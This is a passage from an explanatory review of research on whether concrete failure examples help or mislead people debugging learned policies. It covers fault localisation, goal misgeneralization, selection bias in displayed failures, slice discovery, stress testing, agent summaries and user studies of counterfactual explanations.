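# Do concrete failure examples help or mislead people debugging learned policies?

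## What a failure example is and what debugging a learned policy involves

Concrete failure examples can both help and mislead people who debug learned policies. A recorded failure is good evidence that something is wrong, but people who rely on it alone tend to misjudge how widespread the fault is and whether a repair has removed it. They do better when they follow a structured routine that requires them to write down what went wrong, and when they judge the repair on situations chosen to show what it changed.

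A learned policy is a decision rule, produced by training, that maps an agent's situation to its action. The agent may be a game player, a robot or a language model that uses software tools. Debugging a policy means finding out why it behaves badly and changing it so that it stops. The work usually starts from a failure example, which is a single recorded or constructed case in which a person can see the policy fail. Researchers have run few experiments in which developers repair learned policies from such examples, so much of the evidence comes from related settings, including image classifiers, prompt writing, conventional software, radiology and the psychology of judgement.

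### A delivery robot

Take a robot that carries parcels across an office floor marked out in squares. The state, $s$, is everything the robot's choice can depend on: its own square, the parcel's destination, the obstacles it can detect. The action, $a$, is what it does next, such as moving forward or turning left. The policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs the robot many times, usually in simulation, attaches a number called a reward to each action, and adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The expected return is the average total reward over all the runs the policy might produce:

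$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $t$ counts the steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) use this notation for an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid. The agent earns 4 points for a blue ball, and loses 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step.

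In a similar example, the delivery robot receives 4 for a delivered parcel, minus 3 for driving through a puddle, and minus 0.1 per step, with no discount. The direct route takes 12 steps and the detour takes 20. A policy that always goes direct earns 2.8 on a dry day and minus 0.2 when there is a puddle in the way. If there is a puddle one day in ten, the policy's expected return is 2.5. If someone watches a recording of a day with a puddle and makes the robot always take the detour, the failure disappears but the expected return drops to 2.0. Taking the detour only when there is a puddle would raise it to 2.72. Both repairs fix the recorded run equally well, so no one can tell from the recording which is better.

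### Failure and fault

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, borrow two definitions from software engineering. A failure is "external, incorrect behavior with respect to the requirements", and a fault is the underlying cause or condition that may lead to a failure. The agent in their study played a small strategy game built in StarCraft 2. There were no written requirements, so they counted any visible decision that fell short of the viewer's standards as a failure. Two viewers can therefore disagree about whether a failure has happened, and a bad decision remains a failure even if the agent recovers and wins.

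The faults were in the agent's predictions. It chose its moves by predicting what would happen next, and some predictions broke the rules of the game. In one, a player's base gained health over time, which never happens. A person watching only the replay would see the agent buy some troops, perhaps unwisely, but wouldn't see the impossible prediction that led to the purchase.

Khanna and colleagues looked for faults in the agent's reasoning. Someone repairing a policy also has to look for faults in whatever produced that reasoning. The robot in the puddle may have trained only on dry floors. Its designers may have left water out of the reward, or given it a camera that cannot distinguish a puddle from a shiny tile. Any of these faults could produce the same video.

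### Why the fault is hard to point to

When a conventional program misbehaves, a programmer can often point to a faulty line. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* that a trained network has no such line because its behaviour depends on the network's structure, the training settings, the data and the software that runs the training. Even a second training run with identical settings can produce a slightly different model.

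They also measured how many different changes can repair a single fault. They took 22 faulty networks, nearly all of them classifiers, each with a known fix. From each faulty version they searched outwards by changing one setting at a time, trained every candidate ten times, and kept those that performed at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternative fixes for each fault that researchers had planted, and 28 for each real fault from programmers' forums and code repositories. Three networks that read handwritten digits, an easy task, inflate the first average; the medians are 20 and 13. Even with that many fixes, it is hard to single out one as the correction of the fault. Some may not be true diagnoses at all, because changing a setting can restore accuracy by compensating for a defect that is still there.

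Faults can be harder to find in reinforcement learning because they can occur in more places. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) classifies real faults and includes too little exploration as a root cause. In that case, the agent never tried the better action during training, so it had no experience of it to learn from, even though nothing in the code or data was wrong. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) separates faults specific to reinforcement learning from faults in the neural network, and traces the symptoms and root causes of the reinforcement learning faults alone through eight components.

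Several descriptions of a fault can be true at once. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout. The fault can be placed in the training levels, since putting the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. It can also be placed in the rule the agent learned, although "move right" and "move to the wall" fit the failure equally well.

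To separate those two hypotheses, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right, which favours "move right". Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so each hypothesis was true of a different part of the same agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes the general point that a model's behaviour in a given setting may be consistent with more than one goal. Identifying the goal then requires constructing a case in which the candidate goals lead to different actions, because more recordings from the same setting will not distinguish them.

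Language-model agents are harder to debug because their runs are long. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a run may contain dozens or even hundreds of steps. In most of the failures that matter, the agent runs to the end and returns a wrong answer rather than crashing. A late step may look wrong only because an earlier step corrupted the state it depends on. *FALAT* (Rafi, 2026) tries to trace such problems automatically.

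Researchers commonly define the faulty step as the one whose correction would have made the run succeed. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 failed runs from a benchmark in which annotators had marked this step, and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans in one run, each with its own mistakes. In five, it was unclear which of two agents was at fault; in one run, a supervising agent ordered a click on a button that did not exist, and its subordinate clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. GPT-5, a language model from 2025, agreed with the label in 53% of the clear runs and 7% of the uncertain ones. Bad labels would produce such a gap, but so would the uncertain runs being harder. Ma and colleagues also found that several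 different edits could each make the same run succeed, in which case the definition does not identify a single step.

### What a debugger may see

Failure examples come in several forms, and they carry different information.

- A recorded episode, or trajectory, is the full sequence of states and actions in one run that went wrong. It is the raw material for most work on language-model agents, which can fail silently, with no error message at the point of failure, as the survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes.
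- A constructed worst case is a situation that a tester or a search program has arranged so that the policy does as badly as possible. For the robot, that might be a corridor with a puddle on every short route. It reveals how bad things can get and very little about how often they do.
- A group of similar failures, or slice, gathers cases that seem to share a cause. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed people groups of photographs in which an image model had missed an object, and asked them to describe what the failures had in common.
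- A minimally changed situation, or counterfactual, differs from the original just enough for the agent to act differently: the same corridor with the puddle one square to the left, say, where the robot does turn. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, alter the actions instead. They take the last few actions before a simulated car crash and search for a similar sequence, starting from the same state, that avoids it. This shows how the car could have escaped, which is a different matter from why the policy drove into the crash.
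- A failing test is a small program that runs the policy, compares the result with a stated requirement and reports a pass or a fail. It is also a counterexample, because it proves false the belief that the policy meets the requirement.

Whatever form a failure example takes, a person or program chose it from many cases, and that choice affects what a viewer can learn from it.

### The steps, and what counts as help

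Debugging from examples has six steps, though people sometimes return to earlier steps or skip some. Most experiments cover only one or two of the steps, and an example that helps at one step may do harm at the next.

| Step | What happens | Sign that the example helped |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Someone, or a program, picks which failures to show | People who see this selection do better at later steps than people who see another |
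| Notice | The person sees that there is a fault and where it lies | More real faults found, fewer false reports |
| Generalise | The person states when or why the policy fails (a failure hypothesis) | The statement proves true on new data |
| Search on | The person keeps looking after finding one fault | Further faults found |
| Repair | The person changes the data, reward, design or policy | The repair holds on fresh variants |
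| Check | The person decides whether the repair worked | The verdict agrees with the policy's measured performance |

To measure how many faults people find, researchers need to know beforehand which faults exist. Khanna and colleagues used ten known faults and 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. They computed recall, the share of the ten faults that a person reported, and precision, the share of a person's reports that described real faults. Both measures are needed because someone who flags everything will score well on recall alone. A structured review process raised both. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) set people the simpler task of identifying which of two game-playing agents was flawed. The evidence for language-model agents is thin. *AgentStepper* (2026) had students and doctoral candidates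 locate bugs in software-writing agents, but it had only twelve participants, split into two groups, which is too few to detect anything except a large effect.

A failure hypothesis needs a different test. Johnson and colleagues took each person's description, for instance that the model misses stop signs in snow, and collected up to 40 new images that matched it. They then compared the model's accuracy on all images of that type of object, $D$, with its accuracy on the matching ones, $\Phi$:

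$$\text{Gap} = \text{accuracy on } D - \text{accuracy on } \Phi$$

The hypothesis counts as correct if the gap exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it is correct if the model finds 70% of stop signs overall and 33% of those in snow, but not if it finds 60% of those in snow. Choosing a lower threshold would count more people's hypotheses as correct. The same test would work for the robot, with average return in place of accuracy.

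Testing a repair requires fresh variants, which are new situations that should trigger the same fault and that nobody used in making the repair. Rerunning the original case gives weaker evidence, even if the person reads the rerun perfectly. Solomon and colleagues scored each update to their grid agent twice, once on the board where the person had corrected the agent and once as an average over 18 boards. In the group where every update took effect automatically, the agent improved in 74% of comparisons on the original board and in 65% on the 18-board average. The 18 boards test the policy broadly, so they do not isolate one fault as fresh variants would. Ma and colleagues' method stays even closer to the original case, editing the suspected step in a failed run and replaying from there. A success supports the hypothesis about that run, but the agent has not changed and may fail the same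 way again.

Many studies of explanations use an easier measure, asking people how satisfied they were. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether such ratings reflect what people learn. They had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US state pension. After each practice case, one group got a useful explanation (this person will live long, so should claim later for larger payments), another got an empty one (claiming at 70 produces the most benefit in the long run), and the rest got none. On a later test without help, people given useful explanations were off the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty ones and 2.87 for those given none. The two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them, though this finding only just reached statistical significance. The task involved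 neither failures nor debugging, but the results show that satisfaction ratings can miss a difference in what people learned.

Studies of learned policies have found similar results. Gajcin and Dusparic's participants found corrected action sequences more useful than being shown only which actions were responsible for a crash. They also felt more confident after seeing the sequences, but were no better at diagnosing or correcting new crashes. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the old and new policies replayed on the original board gave the highest ratings for how well they could see what their feedback had changed in the agent. But they were worse at judging whether the agent had improved across the other boards than people who saw a board chosen to bring out differences between the two policies.

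## How failures are selected for display, and what selection hides

Suppose the delivery robot starts working outdoors and records 1,000 episodes. It rains in 200 of them, and 50 end in failure. The person debugging the robot has time to watch ten failures, and in all ten the robot is out in the rain. Rain looks like the problem, but whether it is depends on episodes that this person hasn't seen. Here are two possibilities:

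| | Rainy episodes that fail | Dry episodes that fail | Failure rate in rain | Failure rate in the dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 10 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 5% | 5% |
| World B | 40 of 200 | 10 of 800 | 20% | 1.25% |

Rain has no effect on the robot's failure rate in world A but makes failure 16 times as likely in world B. Both worlds contain at least ten rainy failures, so a tool that displays ten similar rainy failures shows the same screen in both.

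The debugger wants to know P(failure | rain), the share of rainy episodes that fail. A collection of failures gives P(rain | failure), the share of failures that happened in rain. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{rain}) = P(\text{rain} \mid \text{failure}) \times \frac{P(\text{failure})}{P(\text{rain})}$$

In world A this comes to 0.2 × 0.05 / 0.2, or 5%. In world B it is 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.2, or 20%.

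Watching all 50 failures would not show whether rain affects the failure rate. If the policy from world A, which fails 5% of the time whatever the weather, ran in a simulator where it rains in 800 of 1,000 episodes, it would fail about 40 times in the rain and 10 times in the dry. Those are the same counts as in world B, so the two sets of recordings could look identical even though rain matters only in world B.

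Comparing failure rates in rainy and dry weather requires four counts: how many episodes were rainy, how many of those failed, and the same two counts for dry weather. Rain's share of the failures and its share of all episodes are enough to show whether failures are more common in rain. These shares are 80% and 20% in world B, 20% and 20% in world A, and 80% and 80% in the simulator. Even a real difference in rates doesn't prove that rain causes the failures, since rainy episodes may also be darker.

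### Random samples

The simplest way to choose failures is to draw them at random. Johnson and colleagues used this as the baseline in their study of image models, to imitate a developer looking through an unsorted sample of errors. A random draw preserves the mix of failures, so about two in ten would be rainy in world A and eight in ten in world B.

Selection also changes what a debugger can infer from a screen of rainy failures. Ten failures drawn at random would all be rainy about once in ten billion draws in world A, and about 8% of the time in world B. So ten rainy failures are very strong evidence for world B over world A if they were drawn at random, but no evidence either way if a tool searched for ten similar ones. A debugger who doesn't know how the tool chose them can't tell which case applies.

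Random failures often have little in common, so patterns are hard to see. In a study by Johnson and colleagues, participants formed correct hypotheses more often from errors grouped by one clustering tool than from random errors. Sampling from all episodes, including successes, would also preserve the failure rate, but it wastes viewing time. When 5% of episodes fail, a sample of ten contains no failures 60% of the time.

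### Groups of similar failures

Slice discovery tools try to find the pattern automatically. They look for groups of inputs that resemble one another and on which a model does badly, without needing anyone to have labelled the weather beforehand. Researchers have developed them mainly for classifiers. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a tool that works in three steps:

1. It turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs get similar numbers. For photographs it can use CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, which places pictures and phrases in the same space.
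2. It fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of model predictions.
3. It averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and looks for the phrase that best matches what remains. That phrase becomes the description of the slice.

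The second step brings in the errors. For an input with embedding $z$, true label $y$ and prediction $\hat{y}$, the weight of cluster $j$ is proportional to

$$P(S_j)\,P(z \mid S_j)\,\left[P(y \mid S_j)\,P(\hat{y} \mid S_j)\right]^{\gamma}$$

where $P(S_j)$ is the cluster's share of the data. An input therefore joins a cluster partly because it looks like the other members and partly because the model gets it wrong in the same way. Raising $\gamma$ gives the errors more influence.

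*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool called PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot takes an embedding from the model being tested, reduces it to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third, and clusters the result. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which favours large clusters with high error rates.

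That ranking could distinguish the two worlds if episodes were clustered by weather. All rainy episodes together would score 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in world A and 0.2 × 40 = 8 in world B. But confidence is one of the coordinates, so a cluster can form around the failures and leave out the rainy episodes that went well. A cluster containing only world A's ten rainy failures has an error rate of 100% and scores 10, which is higher than the score of 8 for all rainy episodes in world B.

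Plumb and colleagues describe the same problem with photographs. A model might be correct on 90% of pictures that show zebras with people, but a tool that returns only the other 10% could persuade a viewer that the model always fails on such pictures. Printing an accuracy figure beside the pictures doesn't necessarily help. Johnson and colleagues showed viewers the model's accuracy on the 20 displayed images and on the whole test set, but the tool had picked those 20 images partly for the model's errors on them. They suggest that tools should also retrieve counter-evidence, meaning cases where the viewer's hypothesis predicts a failure but the model succeeds. For the robot, these would be rainy episodes that ended in a delivery.

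Finding such cases by automatic search can introduce another bias. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve the 100 images closest to the phrase "a photo of broccoli". The model detected the broccoli in 88% of them, compared with 58% of all the broccoli images in the test set. They suspected that CLIP tends to retrieve clear, unobstructed views. For skis, the detection rate was lower in the retrieved images (62%) than in the full set (74%). They therefore compared retrieved samples with each other, so that the bias would affect both.

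Slice discovery also misses many weak slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known weak slice. Domino identified 36% of these slices, more than earlier tools did. The researchers warn that such a tool can give developers a false sense of security, and advise also running ordinary evaluations on representative test data. The tool's output is most useful as a list of conditions worth measuring.

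### Searching for the worst case

When failures are rare, a developer may have none to sample or cluster, and so has to search for one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides this work into three tasks. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, $p(\mathbf{x})$ its probability, $f(\mathbf{x})$ what happens as a result, and $\psi$ the safety requirement.

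- Falsification looks for any $\mathbf{x}$ that breaks the requirement, so that $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the $\mathbf{x}$ with the highest $p(\mathbf{x})$ among those that break it.
- Failure probability estimation computes $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}]$, the share of all runs that break it when disturbances occur as often as they really do.

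Adversarial search, in which a program chooses disturbances to make the system fail, usually serves the first two tasks. To distinguish near misses from comfortable successes, the program uses a cost function supplied by the developer, often the smallest distance between the system and whatever it must not hit. The program tries disturbances, keeps those that lower the function's value, and stops when the system violates the requirement.

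This kind of search readily finds absurd failures, such as another car swerving into the lane at the last moment and causing a crash that no driver could avoid. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely failure. They train a second agent, the adversary, to choose the disturbances at each step. The adversary receives a fixed reward if the run ends in failure and a penalty equal to the miss distance $d$ if it ends safely. At every step before that it receives $\log p(x \mid s)$, the log probability of the disturbance it chose, which is more negative for less likely disturbances. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so once the adversary can cause a failure reliably, it receives more reward by finding a more probable route to one. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance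 system for aircraft, to find likely ways for two or three aircraft to come dangerously close.

A failure found this way is a counterexample, at least in the simulator, but even the most likely failure doesn't show how often the policy fails. Suppose one fault makes the robot fail along a single path that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and a second fault makes it fail along 100 paths that each occur once in 2,000 runs. A perfect search would return the first path because it is the most likely failure, even though the second fault causes 50 times as many failures.

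*Adaptive Stress Testing* also treats all failures as equally bad, so it may not return the most severe one. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) argues more broadly that falsification methods tend to settle on one failure and leave other possibilities unexplored.

The third task, estimating the probability of failure, supplies the missing frequency. A common technique, importance sampling, makes failures more common during testing and then corrects for the increase. It rained in 80% of the simulator's episodes, but the true figure is 20%, so each rainy failure counts as 0.2/0.8, or a quarter of a failure, and each dry one as 0.8/0.2, or four. The 40 rainy and 10 dry failures become 10 and 40, which are world A's counts, and the overall failure rate comes out at 5%. The correction only works if the developer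 knows how often it really rains. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating this probability also finds individual failures and the most likely one, so a developer who does the third task also completes the other two.

### Moments the agent rates as important

Some tools choose clips by how much is at stake, whether or not anything goes wrong. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use the agent's Q-values for this. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

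$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The program runs the agent through simulations (50 in the experiments) and calculates $I(s)$ at every step. It keeps the five most important states, replacing the least important whenever it finds a more important one, and saves a clip of 40 states around each to give the viewer context. A waiting period between clips prevents overlap. Because the top five states may be similar, a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

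At the start of the delivery robot's indoor route, with the rewards used earlier, going direct is worth 2.8 on a dry day and the detour is worth 2.0, a gap of 0.8. With a puddle in the way, going direct is worth minus 0.2 and the detour is still worth 2.0, so the gap is 2.2. A robot whose value estimates account for puddles will therefore rank the puddle near the top of its highlights. A robot trained only on dry floors may estimate a gap of 0.8 in both situations, so the clip in which it drives into the water gets no priority. The method is weakest where the agent misjudges which situations matter, which is often where the fault is. Amir and Amir acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining the importance values of several agents.

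Amir and Amir tested the clips on 40 people, who had to choose the better of two Pac-Man players. The odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips were especially misleading when the best player faced the worst, apparently because the best one took more risks early on. Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers didn't realise what the summaries had left out.

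In a second experiment, people who compared the two weakest players often mentioned that one of them got caught by a ghost in its HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary. They were right that it was the worse player, but a single capture is weak evidence of how often a player gets caught. Amir and Amir conclude that summaries should include how likely each situation is.

Later tools select what to show in other ways. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that can select states by how often the agent encounters them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes summaries built from landmarks the agent tries to reach, and others that start the agent in states it never saw in training. The second kind is more promising for finding faults. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) lets the viewer request clips that match a description, such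 as a car changing lanes.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses written summaries instead of clips. A program converts 50 episodes into text that records the agent's observations, actions and cumulative reward, and a language model summarises the agent's behaviour from that text. Because the model receives whole episodes, including successes, its summaries can cover typical results as well as striking moments. One summary correctly gave the usual episode length as 15 to 25 steps. But 50 episodes are too few for uncommon failures. In the rain example, they would include about ten rainy episodes, with an average of half a failure in world A and two in world B. The language model may also invent patterns, although an expert evaluation found no significant problem of this kind.

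### Reporting how often each failure happens

In robotics, the usual fault is the opposite one. Many papers give a success rate but hardly describe the failures. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend publishing the success rate together with the categories of failure, a written description of each, its frequency, and pictures or video. They also ask for the number of runs and the starting conditions, which readers need to calculate failure rates and can't get from a set of failures alone.

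Their own example compares two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the other in 14, so the success rates are too close to tell them apart. Six of the first policy's seven failures happened because it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second policy picked up the bar in all 20 runs, and all six of its failures happened when it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. A developer would probably work on different parts of the two policies, and would know from the counts that these were the main problems and not just memorable ones.

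Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran each policy only twice from each of ten starting positions, so two failures from one position are a reason to run more tests there. A failure rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. One of their shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions, but after the team reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight runs from the same positions.

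## Do failure examples help people notice and locate an agent's faults?

Concrete cases can help people find an agent's faults, and in some experiments they help a lot. Most of the gain comes from cases that include something to compare against, such as a similar situation in which the agent would act differently. A recording of the failure alone helps much less.

"Finding a fault" can mean noticing it, naming it, or predicting the failures it will cause. Suppose one of two delivery robots can't detect water. A viewer who notices the fault can pick out the defective robot, one who names it can say that the robot doesn't detect water, and one who predicts its failures will expect it to drive into the wet patch by the lift tomorrow. A viewer may be able to do one of these without the others. Viewers who guess would pick the right robot half the time, and a viewer who knows about the water may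 still not know what the robot will do at a shiny tile. Experiments have mostly tested noticing and naming.

### A fault that people couldn't see on video

The clearest result on noticing faults comes from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, by Olson, Khanna and colleagues. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, an arcade game in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. For one agent, they masked the part of the screen that contains the ship, so its input never showed the ship's position. With extra training, that agent scored almost as well as the normal one.

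The researchers had first tried other planted faults. An agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game under cover. Both faults were too easy to spot. People couldn't detect the final fault by watching the agent, which left plenty of room for another kind of example to help.

That other kind was the counterfactual state, a counterfactual drawn as a game screen. To show what would make the agent choose action $a'$ instead of the one it takes on screen $s$, a program works in three steps:

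1. The agent's network turns the screen into a list of 256 numbers, $A(s)$, from which it calculates a probability for each action. A second network, $E_w$, compresses this list into a shorter one, arranged so that small movements still correspond to realistic internal states.
2. Starting from the compressed list, the program searches for a nearby point $z_w$ at which the agent would favour $a'$.
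3. An image generator redraws the screen from the new action probabilities and a summary of the original screen. Training has stripped the summary of clues about the agent's action, so only the parts of the picture that affect the action should change.

The search in the second step minimises

$$\lVert z_w - E_w(A(s)) \rVert^2 + \log\left(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\right)$$

where $D_w$ reverses the compression and $\pi$ gives the probability of the action. The first term grows with distance from the original, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more likely. The result is roughly the smallest change that alters the agent's choice, with size measured in the agent's internal representation and not in pixels.

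Sixty people without machine learning expertise played the game for five minutes and watched each agent win an episode. The researchers told them that one agent had a faulty sensor, and asked which agent it was and which of four objects it couldn't see. Everyone then studied ten screenshots from each agent. Each screenshot came with a changed screen and a picture highlighting the differences.

The changed screen was a counterfactual state for half the participants and a nearest neighbour for the other half. The nearest neighbour was the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent acted differently. For each screenshot, participants ticked the objects the agent seemed to respond to. At the end they saw a chart of their ticks and answered the original questions again.

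| Answers from 30 people per group | Counterfactual states: before | After | Nearest neighbours: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Chose the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Named the fault | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

Five people named the fault after seeing nearest neighbours, which is close to the one in eight expected from guessing. The fall from 19 to 14 may also be chance. The only baseline was the answers people gave before seeing any explanations, not a separate group that saw none, so practice could explain part of an improvement. But only one group improved, although both had the same practice and the same chart.

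The artificial counterfactual states were more useful here than real frames because they contained few irrelevant differences from the original. In the counterfactual states for the flawed agent, the ship never moved. The nearest real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and in one of them the ship had moved, which hid the fault.

People found the fault without seeing the agent fail, since both agents won the episodes on video. They found it from a pattern across ten comparisons, and many said the highlights and the chart helped. Unlike a developer, they knew that one agent was faulty and had only four possible faults to consider. The researchers had also adjusted the image generator for the flawed agent to make its changes easy to see.

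In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to the two Space Invaders agents and fed the resulting screens back to them. The normal agent took the intended action on 18% of the screens and the flawed agent on 17%, so most of the images were also wrong about what would change the agent's action. Huber and colleagues think the images still exposed the fault because the method is good at leaving unchanged whatever the agent ignores. The method is therefore well suited to finding an object the agent can't see, but there is less reason to trust it with other faults.

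### Understanding an agent and predicting what it will do

Huber and colleagues also built a replacement that uses image translation, the technique other programs use to turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. It learns to turn screens on which the agent goes left into screens on which it goes right. The agents took the intended action on 46% to 70% of the altered screens, depending on the agent.

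They tested both methods with three Pac-Man agents. None was broken, but each had learned from a different reward. One learned from the game's normal scoring, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most. Another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. Online participants saw five situations per agent, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and chose the objects that mattered most to it. The maximum score was three:

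- 0.8 on average for the 30 people who saw no counterfactuals
- 1.18 for the 28 who saw counterfactuals made with Olson and colleagues' method
- 1.65 for the 23 who saw the new ones.

The groups are uneven in size because Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each and then excluded some. One criterion, excluding people who never looked at the counterfactuals, couldn't apply to participants who weren't shown any. Removing careless participants from only two of the groups may have inflated the difference.

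Knowing an agent's goal didn't help people decide when to use it. Participants also chose which agent should play for them if they wanted more points or wanted to survive longer, and neither kind of counterfactual improved their choices. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice requires knowledge of the game as well as the agent. People often assume that a player who survives longer will score more, but an aggressive player can earn more by hunting blue ghosts. A developer can similarly describe what a policy does correctly but misjudge how much that behavior matters. The counterfactuals didn't make participants more satisfied either, and those who saw the older kind were less satisfied than those who saw none.

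*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) directly tested how well people could predict an agent's actions. The agents moved around a small grid and tried to shoot a dragon. The RACCER method looks for counterfactual states that the agent could reach in a few steps, by actions it is likely to take. Participants studied ten situations per agent with counterfactuals, then predicted the agent's action in ten more without them. The 63 people who had seen RACCER's examples were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the 58 who had seen examples made with Huber and colleagues' method. Both groups saw counterfactuals, so the result can't show whether either kind is better than none.

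These predictions were also about ordinary actions by well-trained agents, not about where a faulty agent would fail. Even ordinary actions can be hard to predict. Olson and colleagues decided against a prediction test partly because people using explanations had sometimes done worse than random guessing in earlier research. The closest test involving failures is Gajcin and Dusparic's car-crash experiment, where corrected action sequences didn't help people diagnose new crashes.

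### What a recorded failure adds

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 70 members of the public each watched an agent fail. The agents made coffee in a simple game world, with odd ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The researchers deliberately trained each agent in a layout that never changed, then changed something and asked participants what was different.

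All participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture of the scene the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. Two models produced these pictures. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A reverse world model, trained on the same recordings played backwards, predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action. Given the correct action, the world model predicts the state it would have led to, and the reverse world model then predicts an earlier scene in which the agent would have chosen that action.

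| What the researchers changed | Correct with video and snapshots | Correct with expected scenes as well |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 3% | 27% |
| Moved an essential object | 33% | 86% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 27% | 62% |
| Removed an essential object | 42% | 84% |
| All four | 27% | 65% |

Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time. The recorded failures helped people find the cause, but most answers were still wrong. Adding the expected scenes more than doubled the success rate, and people took no longer.

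The first row matters most for learned policies. The recipe didn't require the missing object, so the agent had apparently come to depend on something irrelevant. That fault is typical of training in one fixed layout, and nearly three-quarters of people missed it even with the extra pictures. Singh and colleagues asked only about the change that triggered the failure, so someone could get every answer right without realising that the underlying fault was the narrow training.

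A recorded failure can also come with a written explanation. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, showed 45 online workers three videos of a simulated kitchen robot succeeding and twelve of it failing. After each failure, participants identified the step that had gone wrong and chose a remedy. One group saw only the videos. A second group also read which step had failed (e.g. the robot couldn't detect the object). A third read both the step and the reason it failed (e.g. something was hiding the object).

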